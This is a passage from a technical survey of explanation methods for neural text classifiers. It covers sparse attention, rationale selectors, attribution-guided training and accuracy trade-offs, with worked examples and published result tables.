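Ordinary attention weights words without random sampling, so backpropagation works on it without estimating the gradient. However, its softmax function gives every word of a 500-word text some weight. Softmax divides the exponential of each word's score by the sum of all the exponentials, and an exponential is always positive. One can hide the small weights from the reader, but the classifier still used them.

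Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give exact zeros. Sparsemax picks the weights p that lie closest to the scores z:

minimise the sum over i of (p(i) − z(i))², with every p(i) at least 0 and all p(i) adding up to 1

Weights that are nonnegative and sum to one form the probability simplex, and finding the point in it closest to a given vector is called projection. With three words, the simplex is a triangle. The projection often lands on an edge, where one word has zero weight, or on a corner, where two do.

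To compute it, one subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

p(i) = max(z(i) − τ, 0)

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose three words have scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. If all three had positive weights, τ would be (2.1 − 1)/3, or about 0.37. This is more than 0.1, so the third word gets a weight of 0. With two words left, τ is (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax gives the same words weights of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

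The weights change smoothly with the scores of the selected words. If the first score rises to 1.21, the threshold rises to 0.505 and the weights become 0.705 and 0.295. A small change in the third score has no effect, so a dropped word provides no learning signal through its own score. It can still be selected again later, because the same network computes all the scores and training on other words also changes the dropped word's score.

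### Entmax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, showed that softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, which they call α-entmax. Softmax is the case α = 1 and sparsemax is α = 2. For any α above 1, the weights are

p(i) = max((α − 1) × z(i) − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

and exact zeros are possible. A common choice is α = 1.5, which halves the scores, subtracts the threshold and squares the result. For the three words above, τ is about −0.18 and the weights are about 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. The third word survives, and its score would have to fall to −0.4 before 1.5-entmax dropped it. Sparsemax drops it at any score up to 0.5.

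The slopes also differ. For sparsemax, they depend only on which words have nonzero weights, so they are the same for weights of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 as for 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Peters and colleagues suggest that the slopes for other values of α may be more informative. They found a fast exact method for α = 1.5, but as *AdaSplash-2* (2026) notes, α-entmax has no direct formula in general, and researchers are still working on faster methods.

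Neither function fixes how many words the model selects. If the three scores double to 2.4, 1.6 and 0.2, sparsemax gives weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the scores halve instead, all three words get positive weights, about 0.58, 0.38 and 0.03. The length of the highlight therefore depends on how far apart the network's scores are.

### Sending the words to a simpler classifier

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, tested whether sparse attention picks useful words. They treat an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, an explainer sends some of the words to a "layperson", and the layperson guesses the classifier's label from those words alone. The layperson is usually a simpler, linear classifier that ignores word order, because a powerful model might guess correctly even from bad explanations. The communication success rate is the share of texts on which the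 layperson's guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention. In the first six rows below, the explainer sent a fixed number of words: 5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the other datasets. In the last row, it sent every word with a nonzero sparsemax weight.

| Words sent | SST | IMDb | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
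| Random words | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Top words by gradient times input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Repeated erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Top words by softmax attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Top words by 1.5-entmax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Top words by sparsemax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| All words with nonzero sparsemax weight | 85.2 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

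All values are percentages. The first four rows explain the same softmax classifier and are directly comparable. The entmax and sparsemax rows explain separately trained classifiers, which may be easier or harder to imitate, so their small leads are weak evidence. Attention clearly beats gradients on film and restaurant reviews. Its lead over erasure is smaller, but erasure also relies on attention here, because it repeatedly deletes the word with the highest attention weight and reruns the classifier.

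The test hardly distinguishes the methods on AgNews, where ten random words already convey the topic in 92% of cases. On SNLI, the explainer selects words only from the first sentence, and the layperson sees the whole second sentence. Even without the selected words, the layperson matches the classifier about 74% of the time.

Sparsemax gave nonzero weight to an average of 13 words per IMDb review, compared with 28 for 1.5-entmax and 24 for HardKuma. HardKuma had a slightly higher success rate, 94.7%, but again for a different classifier. The success rate first rises with the length of the message and then falls, because a layperson that receives the whole text is an ordinary word-counting classifier with no information about which words were important to the other classifier.

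Treviso and Martins repeated the test with people, who saw the selected words in shuffled order for 200 texts per dataset. On IMDb, people recovered the classifier's label 89% of the time from the top softmax attention words, 88% from the words with nonzero sparsemax attention, and 74% from the top gradient words.

### When the explainer learns a code

One can also train the explainer and the layperson together to maximise their success. The explainer can then easily succeed without explaining the classifier's decision. If it has access to the label "negative", it can send any negative word in the review, even if the classifier based its decision on something else. In the extreme case, the two could learn an arbitrary code in which a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative".

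As precautions, Treviso and Martins banned very common words such as "the" from the messages, rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state, and showed it the classifier's label with a probability that rose to only 20% during training. On IMDb, with fewer than three words per review, the machine layperson recovered 98.5% of the labels in the human study's sample and people recovered 96.8%. On SNLI, the machine recovered 93.5% but people recovered only 58.0%, which is worse than with any other explainer the study tested. The machine had probably learned associations between words and labels that mean nothing to a person.

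Another warning sign was how often the explainer reused the same words. When the explainer was always given the label, success on the IMDb validation texts reached 99.9%, but the entropy of its vocabulary, a measure of how varied its word choices were, fell to 3.7, compared with 9 to 12 for the other explainers. A high success rate shows that the words convey the label, which is useful in a highlight, but not that the classifier relied on them.

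### SPECTRA: scores, neighbours and a budget

Guerreiro and Martins kept the deterministic training of sparse attention but added control over length and continuity. The selector gives each token i a score s(i), and the best mask m is the one that maximises

sum over i of s(i) × m(i) + sum over i of r × m(i) × m(i+1)

with at most B tokens kept. The second sum adds a reward r whenever the mask keeps two neighbouring tokens. The budget B is a hard limit, so there is no penalty weight to tune for the length.

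For example, suppose the tokens of "a pleasant amber colour" have scores of 0, 5, 2 and 2.6, with a budget of two tokens and a reward of 1. The mask 0110 has a total of 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the mask 0101 has a total of 5 + 2.6 = 7.6, so "pleasant amber" ranks first. Without the reward, "pleasant" and "colour" would rank first, by 7.6 to 7.

Choosing the single best mask would bring back the zero slopes that block backpropagation. SPECTRA therefore allows blends of masks during training and subtracts half the sum of the squared mask values from the total. In the example, the best blend is 70% of 0110 and 30% of 0101, which gives the tokens mask values of 0, 1, 0.7 and 0.3. If the score of "colour" rises to 2.7, the last two values become 0.65 and 0.35, so backpropagation has a nonzero slope to use.

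Each mask in the blend keeps to the budget, but the blend can let more words through. Its values add up to 2, which is within the budget, yet three words have nonzero values. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which makes the gap between the two masks so large that only 0110 remains.

Dynamic programming finds the best mask without trying them all. It goes through the text once and stores the best partial mask for each number of tokens used so far. Computation time grows with the length of the text times the budget, so long texts take noticeably longer. One pass through the IMDb training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma or plain sparsemax.

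### Random and deterministic selectors against human highlights

The same study compared both kinds of selector with human highlights on beer reviews (appearance) and hotel reviews (location). The table gives the average token-level F1 over five seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Selector | Random draws in training | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function with baseline, one span | Yes | 0.41 (0.37–0.42) | 0.15 (0.14–0.15) |
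| Gumbel-softmax, one span | Yes | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) | 0.36 (0.29–0.48) |
| HardKuma | Yes | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| Sparsemax | No | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| Fusedmax | No | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | No | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

SPECTRA has the best average on beer reviews, and HardKuma has the best on hotel reviews. On beer, HardKuma had by far the best single run, at 0.90, and also the worst, in which it selected no words. An empty selection is easy to notice, so a careful user would discard that run and train again. HardKuma's other four runs average about 0.46, which is still below SPECTRA's average.

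Deterministic training does not guarantee that the share of words selected is stable. Fusedmax, a variant of sparsemax that pushes neighbouring words towards equal weights, selected between 14% and 100% of the words in film-review sentences, depending on the seed. On hotel reviews, sparsemax selected about 3% of the words, while the human highlights cover about 10%. Even if every selected word had been correct, its F1 would have been about 0.46, so its low score is partly due to selecting so few words.

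People marked whole sentences in the annotations, so a selector that picks only the informative words misses the words in between, such as "the" and "with". This also favours methods that select phrases, although SPECTRA too tends to skip such words. The table therefore doesn't show which selector finds the more useful words.

### Pushing ordinary attention towards fewer words

A simpler approach keeps softmax and adds a term to the training loss. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three such terms on recurrent classifiers. They aimed for plausibility and left faithfulness aside.

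The first term penalises the entropy of the attention weights w:

penalty = −λ × sum over i of w(i) × log w(i)

with the logarithm taken to the base of the number of words, so that equal weights cost exactly λ. The softmax weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 cost 0.92λ, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 cost only 0.10λ. The penalty concentrates the weights but never makes one exactly zero.

The second term pulls the weights towards a heuristic map, which gives weight mainly to nouns, verbs and adjectives. On e-SNLI, 73% of human-highlighted tokens belong to these classes. For sentence pairs, a word gets more weight if it is similar to words in the other sentence. For single texts, the weight depends on how often annotators marked the word, so this version still needs human highlights. The third term trains attention on the human highlights directly.

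Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility by how well the attention weights rank the annotated words above the rest. With one recurrent layer, the entropy penalty and human supervision both improved plausibility on e-SNLI, restaurant reviews (Yelp-Hat) and social media posts labelled for hate speech (HateXplain). The heuristic helped on e-SNLI and Yelp-Hat but had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

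The entropy penalty helped only marginally overall and was sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.06 on e-SNLI, the F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one sentence pair, about children lying "on a rug with some wooden bricks", the attention on the first sentence had shrunk to the word "with". Human supervision also reduced performance somewhat on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the annotation instructions, which led people to leave out words that both sentences share. The heuristic was the safest for accuracy, but the resulting plausibility levelled off at the heuristic's own.

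The depth of the network affected plausibility more than any of the three terms did. Plausibility fell as the number of recurrent layers rose from one to three to five, whichever term was used. More layers mix more of the text into each word's vector, which makes the words harder for the attention layer to distinguish.

### What a zero weight leaves in

This mixing is also the main objection to reading sparse attention as a selection of words. The weights usually apply to these mixed (contextual) vectors, not to the words themselves. Suppose the vector for "good" in "not good" contains only the output of the toy classifier used earlier. Sparse attention could give "good" a weight of 1 and "not" a weight of 0. The output is then −1, a negative review. Deleting "not" from the text changes the output to 2, a positive review. The word "not" reverses the prediction despite its zero weight because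 it affects the vector for "good".

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested how common this is in recurrent networks and Transformers on three text classification tasks. They used gradients to measure how evenly the input words influenced each contextual vector, from 0 (only one word has influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). With sparsemax attention, recurrent networks averaged 0.91 on film-review sentences, which in a 19-word sentence is about as spread out as equal influence from 15 words. Transformers had lower values, down to 0.46 on newsgroup posts, but sparsemax and softmax models differed little.

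They also varied the sparsity of attention and found that the input words' influence on the prediction itself stayed widely spread in every setting. The paper claims that sparser attention spreads this influence more widely, but its evidence is a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the spread. By the paper's own definition, a higher setting means sparser attention, so this correlation would mean the opposite. Their other result is clearer. On IMDb, attention weights agreed less with gradient and deletion scores for the input words as attention became sparser.

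Treviso and Martins argued that sparse attention is more faithful by construction because a zero weight removes a word's vector from the calculation. But the word can still affect the result through other words' vectors. Treviso and Martins' high success rates don't rule this out, because a layperson can guess "negative" from the word "awful" even if the classifier picked up the negative tone from the whole sentence.

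Sparse attention can still be useful for studying a model's internal workings. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a language model gets from "large" to its opposite, "small". In the model with sparse attention, five attention components carried 80% of the measured connection, while the same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated result. But these connections are between internal features, which can depend on many words.

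For highlighting words, the remedy is to apply the mask before any mixing, as the model of Lei and colleagues does. SPECTRA's text classifiers do the same by multiplying the mask with the original word embeddings.

Guerreiro and Martins also ran an experiment that suggests how much information can bypass a selection. They used their method to match words between two sentences, with at most six matches per pair on the MNLI dataset, and had the model judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. F1 was 0.75 when the predictor also received the contextual vectors of the first sentence, and 0.68 when information about that sentence could reach it only through the matches.

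## Can attribution scores guide or constrain training?

Attribution scores normally don't affect the classifier they explain, while the selector and predictor of a select-then-predict model are hard to train together. Several methods combine the two approaches. Some use one classifier's scores to choose the input words for another. Others add the scores to the training loss to encourage the classifier to rely on the words that people consider important.

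### A second classifier for the top-scored words

Jain and colleagues call their separately trained model FRESH. Building it takes three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the words of every text with an attribution method, and keep either the words with the highest scores or the span with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier on these shortened texts alone.

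The original classifier scores the words of a new text, and the second classifier then assigns the label from the kept words. FRESH doesn't have to pass gradients through a mask, so it needs neither random sampling nor a smooth substitute for the mask. Jain and colleagues used attention weights and gradients as scores, but any attribution method would work, even one that misrepresents the first classifier.

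This freedom is possible because the highlight explains only the second classifier's decision. In the toy classifier with the output 2g − 3gn, "not good" gets −1 because of both words together, and "not" has the largest absolute score. If FRESH keeps one word, the second classifier receives only "not". It may learn from the training data that texts reduced to "not" are usually negative, and then classify this text as negative from that word alone. The first classifier also classifies the text as negative, but it outputs 0 for "not" alone, so the highlight is not a complete account of its evidence.

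FRESH replaces the original classifier with another, so someone who wants to audit a classifier already in use learns little from it. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected particular words. The selection may even reveal the first classifier's prediction. If the scores measure support for the predicted label, the second classifier may receive only "great" or only "awful" from a mixed review with "great acting" and "awful plot", depending on that prediction.

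FRESH's highlights were more useful to people on some tasks than on others. Crowd workers guessed the labels of 100 texts per dataset from the selected words alone. On film reviews, they were right for 92% of texts with FRESH's continuous spans and 84% with random spans of the same length. On MultiRC, where they judged whether an answer to a question was true, the figures were 69% and 65%.

### A mask for a frozen classifier

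To explain an existing classifier without replacing it, one can leave its parameters alone and learn only the mask. De Cao and colleagues do this with DiffMask, which trains a small additional network to remove as many tokens as possible:

minimise the sum over all texts of the number of tokens kept, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m for every text

Here y is the classifier's output for the full text, ŷ is its output for the masked text, D measures the difference between them, and m is the largest difference allowed. In practice, a self-adjusting weight shared by all texts enforces this limit only on average.

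DiffMask replaces a removed token's embedding with a vector b that it learns during training, because a vector of zeros might mean something to the classifier:

new embedding of token i = z(i) × x(i) + (1 − z(i)) × b

where x(i) is the original embedding and z(i) is the mask value.

The additional network is meant to avoid what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias, the mistake of concluding that a classifier ignored part of its input because removing that part doesn't change the answer. They trained a classifier to read a row of digits and a query naming two digits, such as 8 and 1, and decide whether the row contains more of the first than the second. For 8 and 1, an exhaustive search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer finds a single 8. But the classifier was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s.

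DiffMask therefore uses the classifier's internal state at a given depth to select which tokens to remove. The additional network makes this selection at each layer, and a token rejected at one layer is removed from that layer on. At the embedding layer, DiffMask keeps all the digits, because nothing there shows which ones matter. One layer later, after the classifier has combined the digits with the query, DiffMask keeps only the 8s and 1s. The network learns its rules from the whole dataset. When De Cao and colleagues instead learned a separate mask for each text, the results resembled those of the exhaustive search.

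The correct attribution for the digit task can be worked out because the classifier was small enough to plot its internal states. The plot showed that the first part of the classifier separates the queried digits from the rest, which leaves the second part to count them. A correct attribution should therefore give equal credit to the internal states of all queried digits. De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method's attributions were from this answer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. DiffMask scored 0.00, while integrated gradients and exhaustive search scored 0.27. Two methods that disturb the input with noise scored 0.18 and 0.24.

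This is unusually direct evidence of faithfulness, though for a tiny network. The other controlled test compared learned masks with exhaustive search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words. It used a separate mask for each sentence, and its reference answers were the smallest sufficient sets of words, the kind of answer the digit task had shown to be misleading. It therefore shows only that Hard Concrete masks solve the minimisation problem well, not that the solution describes the classifier's reasoning.

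On a BERT sentiment classifier, DiffMask removed 46% of the tokens without lowering F1, which still leaves more than half the text highlighted. The highlight's length also depends on the chosen layer. For a question about where the Broncos practised, DiffMask dropped the name of their hotel only at layers 13 to 16 of a 24-layer model. In the highest layers, it removed more than 95% of the tokens and still preserved over 90% of the model's answers. Choosing a high layer therefore gives a short highlight, but it may omit words that the model needed earlier, such as the hotel's name. When the model's answer was wrong, DiffMask still kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that the correct answer was still a candidate.

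### A penalty for scores on the wrong words

FRESH and DiffMask leave the scored classifier as it is. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, instead change it with a training method called CREX. It uses deletion scores, averaged over several phrases that contain the word, or computed for whole sentences if the text is long. Where people have marked the important words, the first penalty is

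sum over t of (1 − r(t)) × |s(t)|

averaged over the possible labels. Here s(t) is the score of word t, and r(t) is 1 if people marked the word and 0 if they did not. Suppose that the words of "a dull film with awful acting" have scores of 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2 for one label, and that people marked "dull" and "awful acting". Only "film" adds to the penalty, which is 0.1.

To compute a second term, CREX deletes the marked words and runs the classifier again. This term rewards a large change in the probability of the correct label and an even spread of scores over the remaining words. For texts without human highlights, CREX penalises the sum of |s(t)| over all words, so that only a few words keep high scores. Du and colleagues gave this sparsity term a weight of 0.00001.

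In principle, a classifier can reduce the first penalty to 0 while still relying on irrelevant words. Suppose it relies on two irrelevant words in different parts of the text, and either is enough for its decision. Deleting only one leaves the output unchanged, so both words score 0, like the two personal attacks in the Wikipedia comment, and the penalty is 0. The second term discourages this, because deleting the marked words would leave both irrelevant words in place and hardly change the output. Unmarked texts lack this safeguard, and the sparsity term may even favour redundant evidence over a single decisive word.

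Du and colleagues measured success by how closely the attribution scores matched human highlights on test texts. The divergence between the two fell from 2.86 to 2.24 for a convolutional network on film reviews, and it also fell for the other networks and for beer reviews. But CREX trains these same scores, so the closer match shows only that training achieved its stated aim.

Accuracy on two other collections of film reviews, not used in training, is more informative. The convolutional network improved from 74.3% to 78.4% on one and from 60.7% to 63.2% on the other. A much simpler method, adding the human highlights to the training data as extra texts, reached 76.5% and 63.1%, so much of the gain may come from the additional information rather than from the penalty on scores. A closer match also did not always mean higher accuracy. Using only the first penalty gave a better match than using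 only the second term (2.27 against 2.37) but lower accuracy on the first collection (76.7% against 77.6%).

### Fitting the classifier to the highlight

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with an extractor, a network that scores the words. Their loss has a term for each property they want:

loss = task loss + α1 × comprehensiveness loss + α2 × sufficiency loss + α3 × plausibility loss

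The plausibility loss compares the extractor's scores with human highlights. The two faithfulness losses rerun the classifier without the highlighted words and with only those words. For comprehensiveness,

loss = max(−m, L(full text) − L(text without the highlight)) + m

where L is the negative log-probability of the correct label and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, if the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the highlighted words go, the difference is 0.11 − 1.20 = −1.10, and the loss is 0. If it falls only to 0.80, the loss is 0.88. The sufficiency loss works the same way but penalises a fall when the classifier has only the highlight.

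The highlight consists of the top-scored words, and selecting them this way blocks the gradient from the faithfulness losses to the extractor's scores. When the two networks are separate, the extractor therefore learns only to imitate human highlights, while the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. UNIREX thus makes the highlight more faithful by changing the classifier. In another version, the networks share their lower layers, which all the losses affect, but the extractor's own final layer still learns only from human highlights.

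Chan and colleagues report results on film-review sentences that show how much the classifier adapts. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better.

| Source of the highlight | Faithfulness losses | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |
| Random words | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
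| Human highlights | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
| Reversed human highlights | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| Separate extractor | No | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9 |
| Separate extractor | Yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8 |

With a separate extractor, the faithfulness losses more than double comprehensiveness. These losses do not train the extractor, so the improvement must come from the classifier. Training with reversed highlights, which favour the words people did not mark, gives about the same comprehensiveness as training with the human highlights, so good comprehensiveness does not show that the classifier uses sensible evidence.

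After this training, even random highlights score better on comprehensiveness than integrated gradients do for an ordinary classifier. This may be because the classifier learns to be less confident whenever words are missing, regardless of which ones. That would lower the comprehensiveness loss without changing how the classifier processes a complete text.

The faithfulness scores can also stay good when the classifier performs very poorly. Chan and colleagues applied a classifier trained on film sentiment to hate-speech detection, where its F1 was about 10%. Comprehensiveness was still 0.167 and sufficiency 0.115.

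UNIREX's main practical advantage is that it needs few human highlights. With highlights for only 0.5% of the training texts, its extractor still ranked words much more like people do than integrated gradients did. But a human-like highlight can mislead readers about the prediction. In a small study with 50 sentences, five people saw each sentence with its highlight and guessed which label the model had predicted. They were right 84% of the time for UNIREX, but only 41% of the time, worse than chance, for a select-then-predict model that was also trained on human highlights. This model's highlights closely resembled human ones, but its predictions were often wrong, so the highlights pointed readers to the correct label instead of the predicted one.

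### When only the trained scores change

CREX is an explanation regularisation method, meaning that it adds a training loss that penalises differences between attribution scores and human highlights. The assumption is that a classifier whose scores look more sensible also relies on more sensible words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by training one kind of score to match human highlights and then examining the classifier with other kinds. If the classifier has come to rely on different words, the other scores should change as well.

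They trained a Transformer on film-review sentences 15 times for each setting. Some models had a loss on the top layer's attention weights, and others had one on attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers. Two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, which trace each word's contribution through the network, were used only as checks. The table shows how well each score ranked human-marked words above unmarked ones. Random scores would get 50.

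| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1, film sentences | F1, full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Loss on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
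| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

The loss on top-layer attention more than doubled the agreement between those attention weights and human highlights. Agreement rose by 5.5 points for ALTI and hardly changed for the other scores. In the layer just below the top, it rose only from 37 to 45. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had largely "hacked" the explanation loss.

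This is possible because the top layer assigns weights to vectors that already mix information from several words. If people marked "waste" but the classifier relies on the film's title, a lower layer can copy information about the title into the vector for "waste". Giving "waste" all the attention then reduces the explanation loss to zero, even though the prediction still depends on the title.

Rollout is harder to improve this way because it depends on every layer. With the usual combined loss, it barely improved, since Ferreira and colleagues chose their settings for classification performance. They therefore also trained models under a strict limit that forced the explanation loss close to the lowest value they could reach. With this limit on rollout, all the scores moved towards the human highlights, but F1 fell.

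The results with the strict limit on rollout also show that the checking methods are sensitive enough to detect a change, since they did so when training affected the whole network. However, none of these methods provides a ground truth, and the study covers only sentiment classification with one pre-trained model.

The finding does not carry over directly to CREX because deletion scores depend on the whole network's response, so a classifier cannot satisfy them by moving information between layers. Redundant evidence is a more likely way around them. Ferreira and colleagues did not test deletion scores. Anyone who trains on one kind of score should at least report a different kind too.

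### Why accuracy on new texts can still improve

The loss on top-layer attention improved average F1 by between 0.2 and 2.1 points on all four kinds of review that the models had not seen in training. Some of this improvement came from having fewer runs that produced models that did badly on unfamiliar texts. On full film reviews, this reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 to 2.4. The models that relied most on human-marked words, those with a strict limit on rollout, did worse than the ordinary models on all four kinds of review. Greater reliance on these words therefore does not seem to explain the gains, although a milder degree of it might help.

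Later evidence suggests that the gains are unreliable. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) added a similar loss on last-layer attention to four small language models and tested them on 14 versions of six text-labelling tasks. Average F1 improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. BERT's improvements were usually consistent across three runs, but GPT-Neo's never were. BERT's clearest gain was in recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Neither GPT-Neo nor Pythia improved on this task.

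Kamp and colleagues did not check whether other attribution scores had changed, so their study is not a replication of the 2024 result. BERT's 14% gain may have come from learning to rely on the marked words, or the additional loss may have helped training in some other way.

Kamp and colleagues also tested whether human highlights with good sufficiency scores go with correct predictions, and found nearly the opposite. For three of the four models, texts in the worst tenth for sufficiency, where the classifier depended most on the unmarked words, had more correct predictions than texts in the best tenth. This is partly because they compute sufficiency for the correct label, not the predicted one. A score of 0.8 requires the full text to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.8, so the prediction must be right. A score of −0.8 requires a probability of at most 0.2, so on a two-label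 task the prediction must be wrong. The second score still counts as excellent because the classifier would have predicted the correct label from the highlight alone.

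## How much accuracy does a short selection cost?

A select-then-predict model classifies a text from a fraction of its words and usually makes more mistakes than a classifier that reads all of them. The difference is often only a few percentage points, and in some tests selecting words has raised the score.

### Why fewer words can give a better score

In terms of information, removing words can only hurt. If the selector computes the rationale Z from the text X alone, then for the label Y

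I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. This is the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the full text can run the selector on it, so whatever one can predict from the rationale, one can also predict from the text.

But the inequality describes an ideal classifier, based on the true relationship between texts and labels. A real classifier is trained on a limited number of examples and gives some weight to irrelevant words by accident. Suppose 21 numbers describe each text. One is informative, averaging 1 in positive texts and −1 in negative ones, and the other 20 average zero in both. All 21 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The informative number alone gives the right label 84% of the time.

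A classifier can learn a weight for each number by averaging it over ten training texts, with the sign reversed for negative texts. The irrelevant numbers should get weights of zero, but by chance each gets a weight of about 0.3, either positive or negative. Together, these stray weights lower accuracy to about 72%. With 1,000 training texts, they shrink to about 0.03 and accuracy returns to 84%. Dropping the irrelevant numbers would therefore help a lot with ten texts and hardly at all with 1,000. However, a selector has to use the same few texts to learn which numbers to drop.

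The question-matching experiment of Lei and colleagues may be a real case of this, since their dependent selector scored higher than the full question body (53.0%). However, the gain is fragile, because their independent selector beat the full body with 10% of the words (53.6%) but not with 20% (52.6%), and the development and test data together contain only 400 annotated questions.

Human highlights seem to give much larger gains. When Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the human highlights alone, F1 rose from 89.5 to 91.8 on FEVER and from 65.6 to 85.9 on BoolQ. Removing noise is one possible reason, and another is that the highlights convey the annotator's judgement. An annotator who marks just "awful plot" in a mixed review has already made the judgement the classifier is supposed to make. The inequality doesn't cover such a highlight, because the highlight depends on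 the annotator's understanding as well as on the text. The comparison is also unfair to the full text, because BERT reads at most 512 tokens here. For the long BoolQ passages, "full text" therefore meant a single window that matched the question well.

### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots accuracy against the selection rate. Each point usually represents a separately trained model. The right-hand end represents the full-text classifier. At the left-hand end, no words remain, so a model can only guess the most common label. Readers can use the curve to find the smallest selection rate that reaches the lowest accuracy they would accept, or compare two methods' curves at the same rate to see which is more accurate.

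On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma matched the full-text classifier's score on the validation data when it selected about 40% of the words. On the test data, it scored 45.8% at this rate, compared with 47.4% for the full-text classifier, so validation results can make a short selection look more accurate than it is. A model trained with the score-function gradient scored only 42.2% with the same share of words. Accuracy at a given selection rate therefore depends on the method as well as on how much evidence the texts contain.

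For beer ratings, the vertical axis shows squared error, so lower is better. Lei and colleagues' full-text network had an error of 0.0087, or a typical mistake of about half a star. Their selective model came close to that error using few words.

Later work turned the beer ratings into positive and negative labels, which makes the left-hand end of the curve hard to interpret. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) counts the labels in the annotated test reviews. For smell, 848 are positive and 29 are negative, so a program that always answers "positive" is right 96.7% of the time without reading any of the review. No model in the paper's tables scores above 92.7% for smell. Accuracy on these reviews can still show a large difference between two models, but it is a poor measure of how much a model loses by reading only the selected words.

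### The scores side by side

The table compares each selective model with a full-text model from the same study. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained HardKuma and FRESH on the same six datasets, four of which are in the table. The FRESH rows show results for words chosen using attention weights multiplied by their gradients.

| Model | Dataset | Text encoder | Share kept | Full text | Selected text | Change |
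|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | AskUbuntu | Recurrent | 33% | 53.0 | 55.6 | +2.6 |
| HardKuma | SST, five classes | Recurrent | 40% | 47.4 | 45.8 | −1.6 |
| HardKuma | SST, two classes | Recurrent | 57% | 81.7 | 77.6 | −4.1 |
| HardKuma | IMDb | Recurrent | 2% | 87.4 | 82.0 | −5.4 |
| HardKuma | Yelp | Recurrent | 7% | 96.0 | 92.4 | −3.6 |
| HardKuma | Amazon music reviews | Recurrent | 18% | 67.6 | 66.8 | −0.8 |
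| FRESH | SST, two classes | BERT | 20% | 90.1 | 87.7 | −2.4 |
| FRESH | IMDb | BERT | 2% | 91.1 | 87.9 | −3.2 |
| FRESH | Yelp | BERT | 10% | 96.9 | 94.0 | −2.9 |
| FRESH | Amazon music reviews | BERT | 20% | 70.6 | 66.1 | −4.5 |
| Information bottleneck | FEVER | BERT | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | −4.8 |
| Information bottleneck | MultiRC | BERT | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | −4.7 |
| Information bottleneck | Movie Reviews | BERT | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | −7.0 |
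| Information bottleneck | BoolQ | BERT | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | −0.4 |
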